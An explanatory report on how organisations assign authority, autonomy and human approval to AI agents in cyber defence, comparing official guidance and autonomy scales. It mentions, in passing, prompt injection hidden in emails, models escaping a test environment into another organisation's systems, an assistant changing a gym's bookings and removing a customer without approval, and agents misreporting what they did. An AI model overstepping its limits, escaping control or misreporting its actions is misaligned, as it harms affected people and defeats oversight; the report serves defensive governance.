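# Roles and decision rights for AI agents in cyber defence

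## AI agents in security operations and the decisions to be assigned

Organisations now use AI agents for parts of their cyber defence. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited human intervention. In cyber defence, those tools might search login records, disconnect a laptop from the network, or edit a program that contains a flaw. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a note from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists three uses of AI for defenders: hardening systems, improving the detection and investigation of threats, and automating the response. All three involve decisions, some of which can bring a business to a halt. An organisation that adopts an agent has to settle which decisions the agent may make alone, which need a person's approval,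 which only people may make, and who is accountable for the result.

### The security operations centre

Many of these decisions arise in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that monitor an organisation's networks and respond to attacks. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Best practices for setting up a SOC*, a SOC's main duties are detection and response, but it may also test the organisation's defences, hunt for intruders who haven't triggered an alarm, and audit compliance with regulations. Some organisations buy the service from an outside provider, so the people monitoring the network don't work for the organisation that owns it.

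Much of the work in security operations is telling harmful activity from harmless activity. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate security policy or the law. A large network produces far more events than anyone could read, and only a few are part of incidents.

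Security teams use three kinds of software to detect and respond to threats. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from across the organisation, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts (NCSC). A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform automates part of the response with predefined "playbooks", which specify actions for particular events, such as isolating the source of the problem (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools run on individual machines, where they monitor activity, detect abnormal behaviour and automate containment (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*).

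Suppose an accounts clerk opens an attachment that runs a hidden script. The EDR tool detects the unusual behaviour, the SIEM links it to a login to the clerk's account from another country, and an alert enters the SOC's queue. An analyst first performs triage, judging whether the alert deserves attention and how urgently. Investigation then establishes what the script did, which other machines it reached and what the intruder has gained. Containment stops the intrusion from spreading, in this case by isolating the laptop and disabling the account. The responders then remove the intruder's software and close the way in, and recovery returns the laptop and the account to use. In practice, a team often has to act on a guess and contain an intrusion before it has finished investigating.

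The work of incident response has also grown. When the American guide last appeared, in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and a team usually dealt with each one in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they treat incident response as part of everyday risk management across the organisation.

SOCs commonly divide their analysts into tiers. In *SOC operations*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, tier 1 analysts triage alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents and tier 3 analysts look for threats that no alert has revealed. Engineers maintain the tools, and some teams have specialists who study attackers. In a serious incident, an incident commander directs the response and settles conflicts within it, such as whether to take a payment system offline while customers are using it. The chief information security officer, an executive,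 answers to the organisation's leadership for security as a whole. System owners usually sit outside the SOC. They run the services that depend on the machines the SOC defends, and they bear the consequences when a defender switches one off.

Most alerts never reach an incident commander. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them because the analysts had too much to do. The same paper puts the share of false alerts at "up to 99%" in one place and as much as 80% in another, and the share surely depends on how well each SOC has tuned its rules. The ignored alerts matter for delegation because an agent that takes over triage will often assess alerts that no analyst would have reviewed, so it replaces no human judgement in those cases.

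### How an agent differs from a playbook

SOCs used automation before they had AI agents. SOAR playbooks already block IP addresses, isolate machines and revoke access with little human input. A playbook carries out decisions that people made when they wrote it, whereas an agent makes decisions during the incident.

A playbook's author makes the decision in advance. The author might write that if a file matches known ransomware (software that locks data and demands payment) and the machine is an ordinary laptop, the platform isolates the machine and opens a ticket. Months later, the platform checks the two conditions and carries out the instruction. A colleague can read every branch of the playbook, test it and approve it beforehand. However, Mohsin and colleagues observe that predefined rules often fail to adapt to new patterns of attack.

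An agent receives a goal, such as finding out whether an intruder has taken over an account and limiting the damage. It picks which logs to search, interprets the results and chooses its next step. The NCSC says, in a post reprinted by New Business, that agentic tools "plan, make decisions and take actions on your behalf". Two runs on similar alerts can take different routes, and nobody can know the route in advance. Whoever signs off an agent therefore approves a range of possible decisions, most of which nobody has seen. Some of the material that shapes those decisions may also come from the attacker. An agent that investigates a suspicious email has to read it, and the sender can hide instructions in it, a technique called prompt injection.

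An organisation can combine agents with playbooks. For example, an agent can decide whether to isolate a machine, and a tested playbook can then isolate it. The agent has no freedom in how the action is carried out, but it can still choose the wrong action.

### Authority, autonomy, accountability and decision rights

At least four aspects of delegating work to an agent can vary independently, though people often discuss delegation as a single scale from less trust to more. An agent that removes phishing messages (emails that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money) from staff mailboxes illustrates this.

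The agent's *authority* is what it is allowed to do. The organisation might let it quarantine messages from employees' mailboxes but forbid it to delete them permanently or to touch the legal department's mail.

Its *autonomy* is how independently it may use that authority. With the same authority, the agent might present each message to an analyst and wait for a decision, or clear a thousand mailboxes overnight without asking anyone. A manager who requires the agent to ask first reduces its autonomy without changing its authority.

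*Accountability* belongs to a person, the named holder of a role who answers for the agent's actions and decides whether its authority continues. If the agent quarantines a genuine invitation to tender and the company misses the deadline, the accountable person, who might be the head of email security, has to explain the loss to the directors and choose whether to narrow the agent's authority, correct the agent or switch it off. That person remains accountable however much autonomy the agent has.

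A *decision right* is the recorded authority of a person or agent to decide on a given kind of action within stated limits. For example, the phishing agent might have the right to decide whether to quarantine a message that an employee has reported, provided no more than fifty mailboxes contain it. Above fifty, the senior analyst on shift would decide. Because the right is recorded, an analyst can look it up during an incident, and an auditor can later compare it with what happened.

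How much autonomy to give is a choice that the NCSC wants organisations to make early. As the technology news site DIGIT reported, the agency recommends that they first determine how much autonomy an agent actually needs, since some agents merely make suggestions while others can act on live systems with very little human involvement. Researchers have drawn up numbered scales for this, Mohsin and colleagues' among them with five levels, but everyday discussion mostly uses three positions for the human:

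- With a *human in the loop*, a person approves an action before it takes effect. The phishing agent lists the messages it would remove, and an analyst agrees or refuses.
- With a *human on the loop*, a person watches while the agent acts and can intervene. The messages disappear as the analyst follows along, with the means to halt the agent and restore them.
- With a *human out of the loop*, the agent acts without human review at the time, and any check comes afterwards. Someone reads through the night's removals in the morning.

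These positions apply to types of action, so one agent can occupy all three. The phishing agent might quarantine a reported message without supervision, quarantine an unreported one while an analyst monitors it, and need approval before it blocks a supplier's entire domain. Assigning a position does not by itself guarantee effective oversight. A person in the loop can approve a mistake, and a person on the loop has to keep up with the agent. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* describes the agency's concern that agents' speed makes problems harder to spot.

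### Why the assignment is hard

Attackers also use AI agents, and a defender who waits for approval gives them time. At the end of November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of "agentic offensive frameworks", packages in which AI agents automate stages of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency had already responded to numerous incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The techniques and targeted flaws were not new, but the speed, scale and cost of the attacks had changed. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a parallel British warning that attackers can now work quickly, persistently and at low cost, using cheap open models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in a post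 covered by The Record that AI can cut the time needed for reconnaissance and finding flaws from weeks to minutes.

This evidence is official testimony about incidents that the agencies handled. Neither CISA's alert nor the passage Whitehouse quotes gives the number of incidents or the time between first entry and damage, which is needed to judge whether a ten-minute wait for approval is acceptable. For the average breach, approval has not been the main source of delay. Mohsin and colleagues cite IBM's Cost of a Data Breach Report, in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach and another 73 to contain it. The case for letting agents act without approval rests on fast attacks, and for slow ones an agent that only provides earlier detection would help more.

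The case for speed has to be weighed against the harm that a defender can do. This is the theme of NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), a September post by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. He starts with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that the problems of attack are all technical and those of defence are all political. Martin (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An exploit either works or it does not, and automated tools do well with such a clear measure of success. Defensive work often has none. Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A failed attack may have no further consequences, whereas a faulty patch can take down the staff's remote access and a bad firewall rule can break a business function. Chismon concludes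 that, because success is so hard to measure and failure can do so much damage, every defensive action needs a person who judges it beforehand and takes responsibility for the outcome. He adds that some directors would see an outage caused by defenders as much like one caused by an attacker, except that they could complain to the defenders.

The "political" half of the maxim covers obstacles that AI does not remove. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the post, repeats its examples: getting the budget to replace an old server, finding a time to take a system down for patching, and winning approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. Unlike attackers, whose whole job is the attack, defenders have to balance security against many other priorities.

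Chismon argues from the structure of the two tasks and, in Martin's account, offers no measurements. The argument fits patches and firewall changes well, because taking an hour to think does little harm and an error can spread across the company. It fits containment less well. When ransomware is moving through a network, leaving a machine connected also affects live systems, and waiting for a human to decide may do more harm than isolating the wrong laptop for an afternoon. The signal of success is also only partly missing, since a tool can confirm at once that it has cut a laptop off, even if it may take a day to establish whether it should have.

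Chismon advises defenders to begin with low-risk uses of agents, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. Joint guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence partners also recommends starting with low-risk uses. For anything further, the post offers a way to judge the risk of automating a task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Based on these criteria, Heaton suggests starting with tasks where the tool advises a person, covers a bounded set of systems and does nothing that is hard to undo. The NCSC is meanwhile building Cyber Shield, a national capability in which agents are meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

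Organisations can ease the conflict by weighing the trade-offs before an attack. CISA tells them to designate authorised users who can perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. The SOC and the owner of a payment server, for example, can then agree in advance whether the SOC may isolate it. CISA gives this authority to people. Extending it to an agent means writing down, for each kind of action, which machines it covers, what evidence the agent must have and when a person takes over. The agent will still meet cases that the people who wrote these rules did not foresee.

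## What cyber agencies and standards bodies ask for

National cyber agencies and standards bodies have published a good deal of advice on how people should control AI agents. The advice is voluntary, although some of the organisations it addresses also have legal duties. It still matters because a company whose agent takes down a payment system will have to explain why it let the agent act, and its customers can compare that explanation with the advice.

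The agencies agree that people should approve actions that could do serious damage, that somebody should be responsible for each agent, and that the organisation should keep logs and be able to stop the agent at once. They don't settle which defensive actions count as seriously damaging, and they say little about the harm an attacker can do while an agent waits for approval.

### The Five Eyes guidance

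The most detailed official text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote it with five other agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: CISA and the National Security Agency in the US, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May 2026. It covers agents of every kind, from calendar assistants to procurement systems, so security teams have to work out for themselves how it applies to isolating a laptop or disabling an account.

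The agencies ask organisations to consider first whether they need an agent. A simpler tool may do the job at lower risk, and some processes are not worth keeping. In a SOC where most alerts are false, this could mean fixing the detection rules before using an agent to handle the alerts.

For organisations that go ahead, the joint guidance groups the risks under five headings. *Privilege* risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. In the agencies' example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and never reviews it. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because the entries carry a trusted agent's name. *Design and configuration* risks come from how people set up an agent, for instance when the system checks permissions only at start-up.

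*Behaviour* risks cover agents that act in ways nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. In the agencies' longer example, an update agent has permission to write files anywhere on a company's devices so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. Its broad permissions therefore give any employee who can talk to it a way to destroy evidence.

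*Structural* risks come from the links between agents, tools and outside systems, where one agent's error becomes another's input. *Accountability* risks arise because investigators may struggle to tell which agent, or which person's design choice, caused a result when several agents each did part of the job. The same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs, and the logs can be so long and repetitive that the useful entries are hard to find. After an intrusion, a SOC may therefore have to reconstruct what its own agent did as well as what the attacker did.

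These scenarios are invented, and the agencies give no figures for how often such failures happen. They also write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Their advice is expert judgement, but at least one small real case fits it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not reverse the removal.

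### What the agencies want people to approve

The agencies want a system's designers or operators to decide when an agent needs human approval, and they rule out leaving that decision to the agent. If an agent rated the risk of its own actions, an attacker could use prompt injection to make it rate disabling an administrator's account as low risk.

When an organisation buys its agents, the "designer" in this rule may be the vendor, whose default settings then determine when the customer's own analysts get a say. The buyer would need to find out what those defaults are and change them wherever it judges the risk differently.

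According to the joint guidance, agents should never carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval. The organisation identifies these actions through a risk assessment that classifies each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies say mistakes in system resets, the deletion of critical records and network egress (traffic leaving the organisation's network) are serious enough that these actions need a checkpoint. They also want any request to delete logs to be quarantined until a person has reviewed it.

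Taken literally, the egress example would require a person to approve much ordinary security work. An agent that checks suspicious files against an outside database sends a request out of the network each time, perhaps thousands of times a day, and nobody could approve every lookup. Under a workable policy, a person would approve the database once as a destination, and the agent would need individual approval only for requests sent elsewhere.

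The agencies also suggest letting several agents approve moderate-stakes actions without a person, and requiring a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Approval by agents alone could suit containment, since a checking agent can answer in seconds. However, the agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents, and that agents can accept one another's false outputs as true. Two agents that use the same model and read the same doctored log may well make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two analysts who looked at the case separately.

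The guidance is much vaguer about who should hold these powers. The agencies say organisations should define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and assign responsibility for errors, but they don't suggest which roles should take these on. They are more exact about records, and say operators should log prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, along with any change to an agent's identity or privileges. Agents should not be able to write to the logs. Because some AI systems have misreported what they did, the agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with system logs.

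### Australian and British advice since May

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published another note on the subject on 24 July. It followed a test in which AI models running without their usual safeguards got out of their test environment and into another organisation's systems to finish their assigned task. The Directorate took the test as evidence that agents can be both dangerous and useful. It sees potential for agents to become a "force multiplier" for defenders and encourages organisations to keep adopting AI for security.

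The note's conditions largely repeat the May guidance: human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, minimal permissions, continuous monitoring and regular attempts to break the system. The note puts more weight on what happens after an action. Organisations should be able to review and audit anything an agent does and, where necessary, reverse it. For a defender, actions that look similar in a list of tools can differ in how reversible they are. A SOC can reconnect an isolated laptop in minutes, but if an agent wipes a laptop, its files may be lost for good. The Directorate has also released guidance on agent "harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* presents them as a factor in governance as well as security.

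Britain's NCSC published interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised. The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments where agents will have significant autonomy. The NCSC and its partners had discouraged this kind of use in May, but the new advice assumes it will happen and helps organisations make it less dangerous.

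Before deployment, the NCSC wants organisations to write down which activities are in and out of the agent's scope, and which "red lines" it must never cross. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agent's instructions should also make clear when it has to stop and ask a person. A model works from a limited amount of text, and during a long investigation the system may compress that text to make room and lose a constraint. An agent told at nine in the morning to leave the payment servers alone may no longer have that instruction by noon. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions and warns organisations to back them with technical controls.

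For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, real-time monitoring and, in Turner's words, "named individuals or groups" responsible for the agent's activity. A group is the weaker choice because each member can assume that a colleague is watching. The NCSC also wants the logs to include access records, proxy activity and network traffic from the agent's environment as well as the agent's own transcript, if possible in a form that nobody can alter.

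Organisations may want to run their first experiments in office hours, when more people are around to supervise, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have worked reliably. That is sensible for a trial, but it delays much of the benefit to a SOC. A small team has the fewest analysts on duty at night and on weekends, so an agent that could act alone would help it most then.

The NCSC and its partners were still developing formal guidance to replace the interim advice from August when Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* appeared. Anyone basing a policy on the interim advice should check whether the formal guidance has been published. In the meantime, the NCSC wants organisations to reassess regularly whether the autonomy they have granted still fits the risk they are willing to accept.

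### Low-risk tasks and defence at machine speed

In May the six agencies wrote that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Some of the same agencies have far larger plans for their own defences, and these include higher-risk tasks. The director of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, wants to build agentic AI into "machine-speed cyber defence", a phrase that Computer Weekly quotes. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, has described agents that would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention.

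Timing explains part of the difference. The May guidance advises caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, so the agencies can believe that agents will one day defend networks alone but should not do so yet. Martin reports the same view from Dave Chismon of the NCSC, who wrote that agentic defence is not ready to be relied on and that organisations should meanwhile keep improving their security by traditional means. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists requirements for the NCSC's planned Cyber Shield. They include reliable and explainable AI that defenders can use confidently on live systems, which implies that defenders do not have it now.

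How long organisations can safely wait depends on the attackers, and the agencies' statements suggest it may not be long. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Martin wrote in September that software makers were issuing patches at a record rate but no matching rise in attacks had yet appeared. By the end of November, CISA was reporting numerous incidents that involved AI-driven attack tools, so the case for waiting is weaker in December than it was in May.

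The wording on low-risk tasks has also softened. The May guidance restricts agents to these tasks in its introduction, but its conclusion advises organisations to start with them and deploy incrementally. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate kept the advice to start with low-risk tasks but dropped the restriction, and described how agents' autonomy, privileges and scope could then expand. Organisations can therefore cite official advice for treating low-risk work as a starting point.

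The stricter wording would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work, so a SOC could do very little with them. Triage means reading staff emails, login records and details of the organisation's own weaknesses, all of which are sensitive, and containment is risky because it changes live systems. Agents could still summarise public reports about attackers, which is roughly the use Chismon suggests starting with.

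The May guidance makes more sense if "low-risk" describes the whole arrangement, including the agent's access and the person who approves its actions, and not just the task. The guidance includes rules for high-impact actions, which the agencies would hardly need if agents did only low-risk tasks. The agencies also ask for mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier activities by itself. On this reading, an agent may investigate an intrusion and recommend isolating a server if its access is narrow and a person makes the decision. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly describes AI in cyber defence as support for analysis, prioritisation and defensive decision-making.

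That reading limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't make the defence any faster. The criteria in the May guidance (impact, likelihood and reversibility) and the five that Chismon proposed in September all measure the harm of acting, and none measures the harm of waiting. Suppose an agent proposes to isolate a payment server. Because the impact is high, a person has to approve it, whether the evidence is one odd login or ransomware that is already encrypting the server's files. In the ransomware case, the server will be out of service either way, and a delay only lets the attacker destroy more.

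An organisation can add the harm that delay could cause to its own assessment, but attackers could exploit this. Almost any alert can look urgent, and an attacker who knows that urgent actions skip approval could fake an emergency to make the defender's agent shut down the defender's own server. A rule for urgent cases is safe only if it depends on evidence that is hard to forge, such as several independent sensors reporting mass encryption, and if the server's owner agreed to it beforehand. None of the agencies has published such a rule for containment, so each organisation has to write its own.

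### NIST, ISO and Singapore

General standards for AI and cyber security focus more on how an organisation assigns roles than on particular actions. The joint guidance lists one of them, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a resource. Version 1.0 dates from January 2023, before agents were in wide use. It divides AI risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under these, an organisation defines separate roles for the people who use an AI system and those who oversee it, documents how the oversight works, and makes someone responsible for overriding or deactivating a system that strays from its intended use. The framework leaves each organisation to decide which of an agent's actions need approval.

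NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in February 2024, covers cyber risk in general. It added a "govern" function to the existing five (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). One outcome under the new function is that an organisation establishes, communicates and enforces roles, responsibilities and authorities. NIST wrote this with people in mind, but it extends naturally to agents. An agent that can disable an account exercises an authority that an analyst would otherwise hold, so the agent's authorities belong in the same record as the analyst's.

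In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft's three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attacks that use AI. NIST's work specifically on agents began later, in February 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. One of NIST's early topics was agents' identity and authorisation. Defenders most need a common standard there, because a decision right is of little use if the network can't identify the agent making a request.

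ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes for governing an organisation's use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. Top management has to assign responsibilities and authorities, and the standard's controls include event logs for AI systems in use. A certificate is useful evidence that the organisation has a process for making these decisions. It doesn't show that a particular agent has sensible limits, so a customer who relies on a security provider's certificate should still ask what the provider's agents may do without approval.

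Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Like the Five Eyes agencies, the framework recommends that organisations limit risks before deployment, allocate responsibility among the people involved, and set checkpoints where a person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a different test, which checks whether an agent can get around its human approvers. Even if an agent never tries to evade approval, a tired analyst may approve everything it proposes, and only an audit of the analyst's decisions would reveal that.

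### The frameworks compared

The frameworks differ most in how specifically they address individual actions. The Five Eyes and Singaporean texts give examples or criteria that a SOC can apply to its own list of actions, while the NIST and ISO documents provide a structure for recording its decisions. NIST and Singapore may revise their texts, so the table gives the date of each edition.

| Framework | Who must be named | What needs approval | What must be logged | What the organisation must settle itself |
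|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Five Eyes guidance, May 2026 | Owners of the risk and of responsibility for errors; no specific role | High-impact actions; costly mistakes such as system resets, network egress and deletion of critical records | Prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning, decisions, actions, privilege changes | Which defensive actions are high-impact, and how to weigh delay |
| Australian Signals Directorate, July 2026 | No specific role; asks for accountability mechanisms | High-impact or sensitive actions | Agents' activities, actions and outcomes | When confidence is high enough to widen autonomy |
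| NCSC interim advice, August 2026, as reported by Turner | Individuals or groups responsible for agent activity | Depends on the consequences; instructions say when the agent must stop and ask | Transcripts and traces, access logs, proxy activity, network traffic | How much autonomy the agent needs, its red lines and the acceptable risk |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, January 2023 | People who oversee the system and people who can deactivate it | No list of actions | Incidents and errors, and the response to them | Which decisions stay with people |
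| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, February 2024 | Holders of cyber security roles and authorities | No list of actions | System events, for continuous monitoring | How an agent's authority fits beside an analyst's |
| ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | Holders of AI roles, assigned by top management | No list of actions | Events while the AI system is in use | The limits on each agent |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework, January 2026 | People responsible inside and outside the organisation | High-stakes or irreversible actions | Agents' behaviour after deployment | Where the checkpoints go, and how to audit the approvers |

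## Scales for describing how independently an agent acts

The agencies tell organisations to decide how much autonomy each agent needs, but offer no common way to express it. Researchers and security practitioners have proposed scales, usually with five or six numbered levels, that run from a person doing everything to an agent acting alone. The numbers are convenient in a policy or contract but easy to misread, because the scales often measure different things.

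### From undersea vehicles to four functions

Scales of agent independence go back to work on remote-controlled submersibles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer's help, and set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer does the whole job on its own. Some levels differ only slightly from the next. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time.

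Level 6 would suit some containment decisions. For example, an agent could announce that it will disconnect a server in two minutes unless somebody objects. At night, doing this could be faster than waiting for approval, but silence might only mean that nobody saw the message. The newer scales for AI agents have no separate level for this arrangement.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. That year he helped refine them in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each function.

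The accounts clerk's laptop shows why it helps to rate each function separately. An agent might collect the login records and connect them to the hidden script without asking anyone, but only recommend isolating the laptop. Once an analyst agrees, a playbook isolates it automatically. Automation is then high for collection, analysis and action but low for the decision, and a single rating can't show that difference.

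Even when an analyst makes the decision, they depend on what the agent collected. If the agent never searched the records of a second infected machine, the analyst will approve isolating one laptop and think the incident is over. The four functions also overlap more in an AI agent than in older systems. An agent reads one result, decides what to search for next and searches again, so it may make hundreds of small decisions before it recommends anything. An organisation that reserves "the decision" for a person therefore has to specify which decision it means.

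### Driving levels in the security operations centre

Most security scales for agent autonomy are modelled on the levels used for driving automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six such levels in its J3016 standard, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car controls steering and speed while the driver watches the road. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) credits the standard with giving regulators, manufacturers, insurers and the public a shared vocabulary. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wanted something similar for AI agents.

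Driving is an imperfect analogy for security work. It is one continuous task with one driver, whereas a security agent may read an email, disable an account and restart a server within a minute. A car in trouble can often pull over, but a SOC has no equivalent because an agent that stops halfway through containment leaves the intruder free to continue.

Mohsin and colleagues adapted the driving levels to the SOC, with an example for each of their five levels:

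- *Level 0, manual.* Analysts read raw logs, compare firewall records and block addresses one by one.
- *Level 1, AI-assisted.* A model scores alerts by severity and recommends actions. Analysts review the serious alerts and reset passwords or quarantine files themselves.
- *Level 2, semi-autonomous.* A SOAR platform starts to isolate machines when it detects malware, but waits for an analyst before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account.
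- *Level 3, conditionally autonomous.* The AI removes phishing emails, blocks malicious addresses and isolates infected machines. Analysts review its work periodically and step in when it reports uncertainty or a new kind of attack.
- *Level 4, fully autonomous.* The AI hunts for threats, contains ransomware, starts the recovery, writes the reports and updates its own detection models. Analysts audit its decisions and set policy.

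The boundaries between levels are not always clear. The Level 2 example combines two arrangements, in which the platform can isolate an ordinary laptop on its own but needs approval to isolate a critical server. Mohsin and colleagues also classify Level 2 as human on the loop, although an analyst who must approve an action before it takes effect is in the loop.

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) also has five levels, L0 to L4, but defines them by when a person checks the work. At L0 (manual), the AI plays no part. At L1 (advisory), it recommends and drafts, and a person performs every action. At L2 (supervised), the AI performs each action after a person approves it. At L3 (conditional), it acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions. At L4 (independent), a person only audits the work afterwards.

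Zeltser places the largest jump in authority between L2 and L3, where actions begin to take effect without individual approval. The move from L1 to L2 is a smaller jump because a person still decides each time, though it looks larger from outside since the AI starts doing things itself. Zeltser also assigns levels to kinds of action, so one agent might read logs at L4 and disable accounts at L2. Parasuraman and his co-authors had instead varied the level by stage of work.

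### The same number on different scales

Reavis proposed six levels for discussion, numbered 0 to 5. The lowest levels are numbered one below their equivalents on Zeltser's scale. An AI that only informs people is at Level 0 instead of L1, and one that needs approval for every action is at Level 1 instead of L2. At Level 2 a person approves a plan, such as a set of changes to a program, and the AI then makes dozens of changes without asking again. At Level 3 the AI makes decisions within boundaries, which might let it edit configuration files but not delete them, or work on test systems but not live ones. At Level 4 people watch for anomalies and intervene. At Level 5 the AI can also set its own goals, and Reavis considers this level unsuitable for any business today.

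A scale for security work should have a separate level for approving a whole plan. An analyst who approves "contain this intrusion" may have agreed to isolate three laptops or half the company's computers, depending on what the agent finds next. Zeltser's scale has no such level, so an organisation using it would have to decide whether approving a plan counts as L2 or L3.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator (level 1) directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator (level 2) shares the tasks and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant (level 3) gives advice and feedback while the agent leads. An approver (level 4) deals only with problems the agent can't resolve and consequential actions that need permission. An observer (level 5) can only read the activity logs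 and press an emergency off-switch.

Scales can also cause confusion by using the same label for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues uses "consultant" at level 2 for an AI that a person calls on for substantial help, while Feng and colleagues use it at level 3 for the person.

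The table matches each arrangement to the nearest level on four scales. The matches are approximate, and Feng and colleagues' level 2 has no close counterpart on the other three scales.

| Arrangement | Mohsin and colleagues | Zeltser | Reavis | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises; a person performs every action | 1 | L1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI acts after a person approves each action | 2, for critical actions | L2 | 1 | 1 |
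| AI carries out a plan that a person has approved | None | None | 2 | 3, roughly |
| AI acts within limits and refers exceptions to a person | 3 | L3 | 3 | 4 |
| AI acts across a broad area while people watch for trouble | None | None | 4 | 5 |
| AI acts alone and people audit afterwards | 4 | L4 | None | 5 |
| AI sets its own goals | None | None | 5 | None |

Suppose a provider advertises a "Level 4" containment agent. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent asks a person before it takes a consequential action. On Reavis's scale, staff watch the agent and step in if something looks wrong. On Zeltser's scale, nobody has to review the agent's actions until the audit. A customer who assumed the first scale would expect a phone call before the agent took the payment server offline, but might not get one if the provider meant either of the other two.

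Agents at the same level can also differ in whether a person directs them, because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, including another AI agent. If a triage agent orders a second agent to run each log search, the second agent is at level 1, the lowest level of autonomy on the scale, even though no person is involved. Many SOC tasks also start with an automatic alert, so it may be unclear who the user is. A security team using this scale should count only people as users.

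### A formula for autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues go beyond describing levels and give a formula for the autonomy that suits a task:

A = 1 − (λ1·C + λ2·R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI. The weights λ1 and λ2 determine how much complexity and risk count. C, R, T and both weights range from 0 to 1. The first bracket measures how demanding the task is, and the second measures the lack of trust. Multiplying the two brackets gives the amount to subtract from full autonomy.

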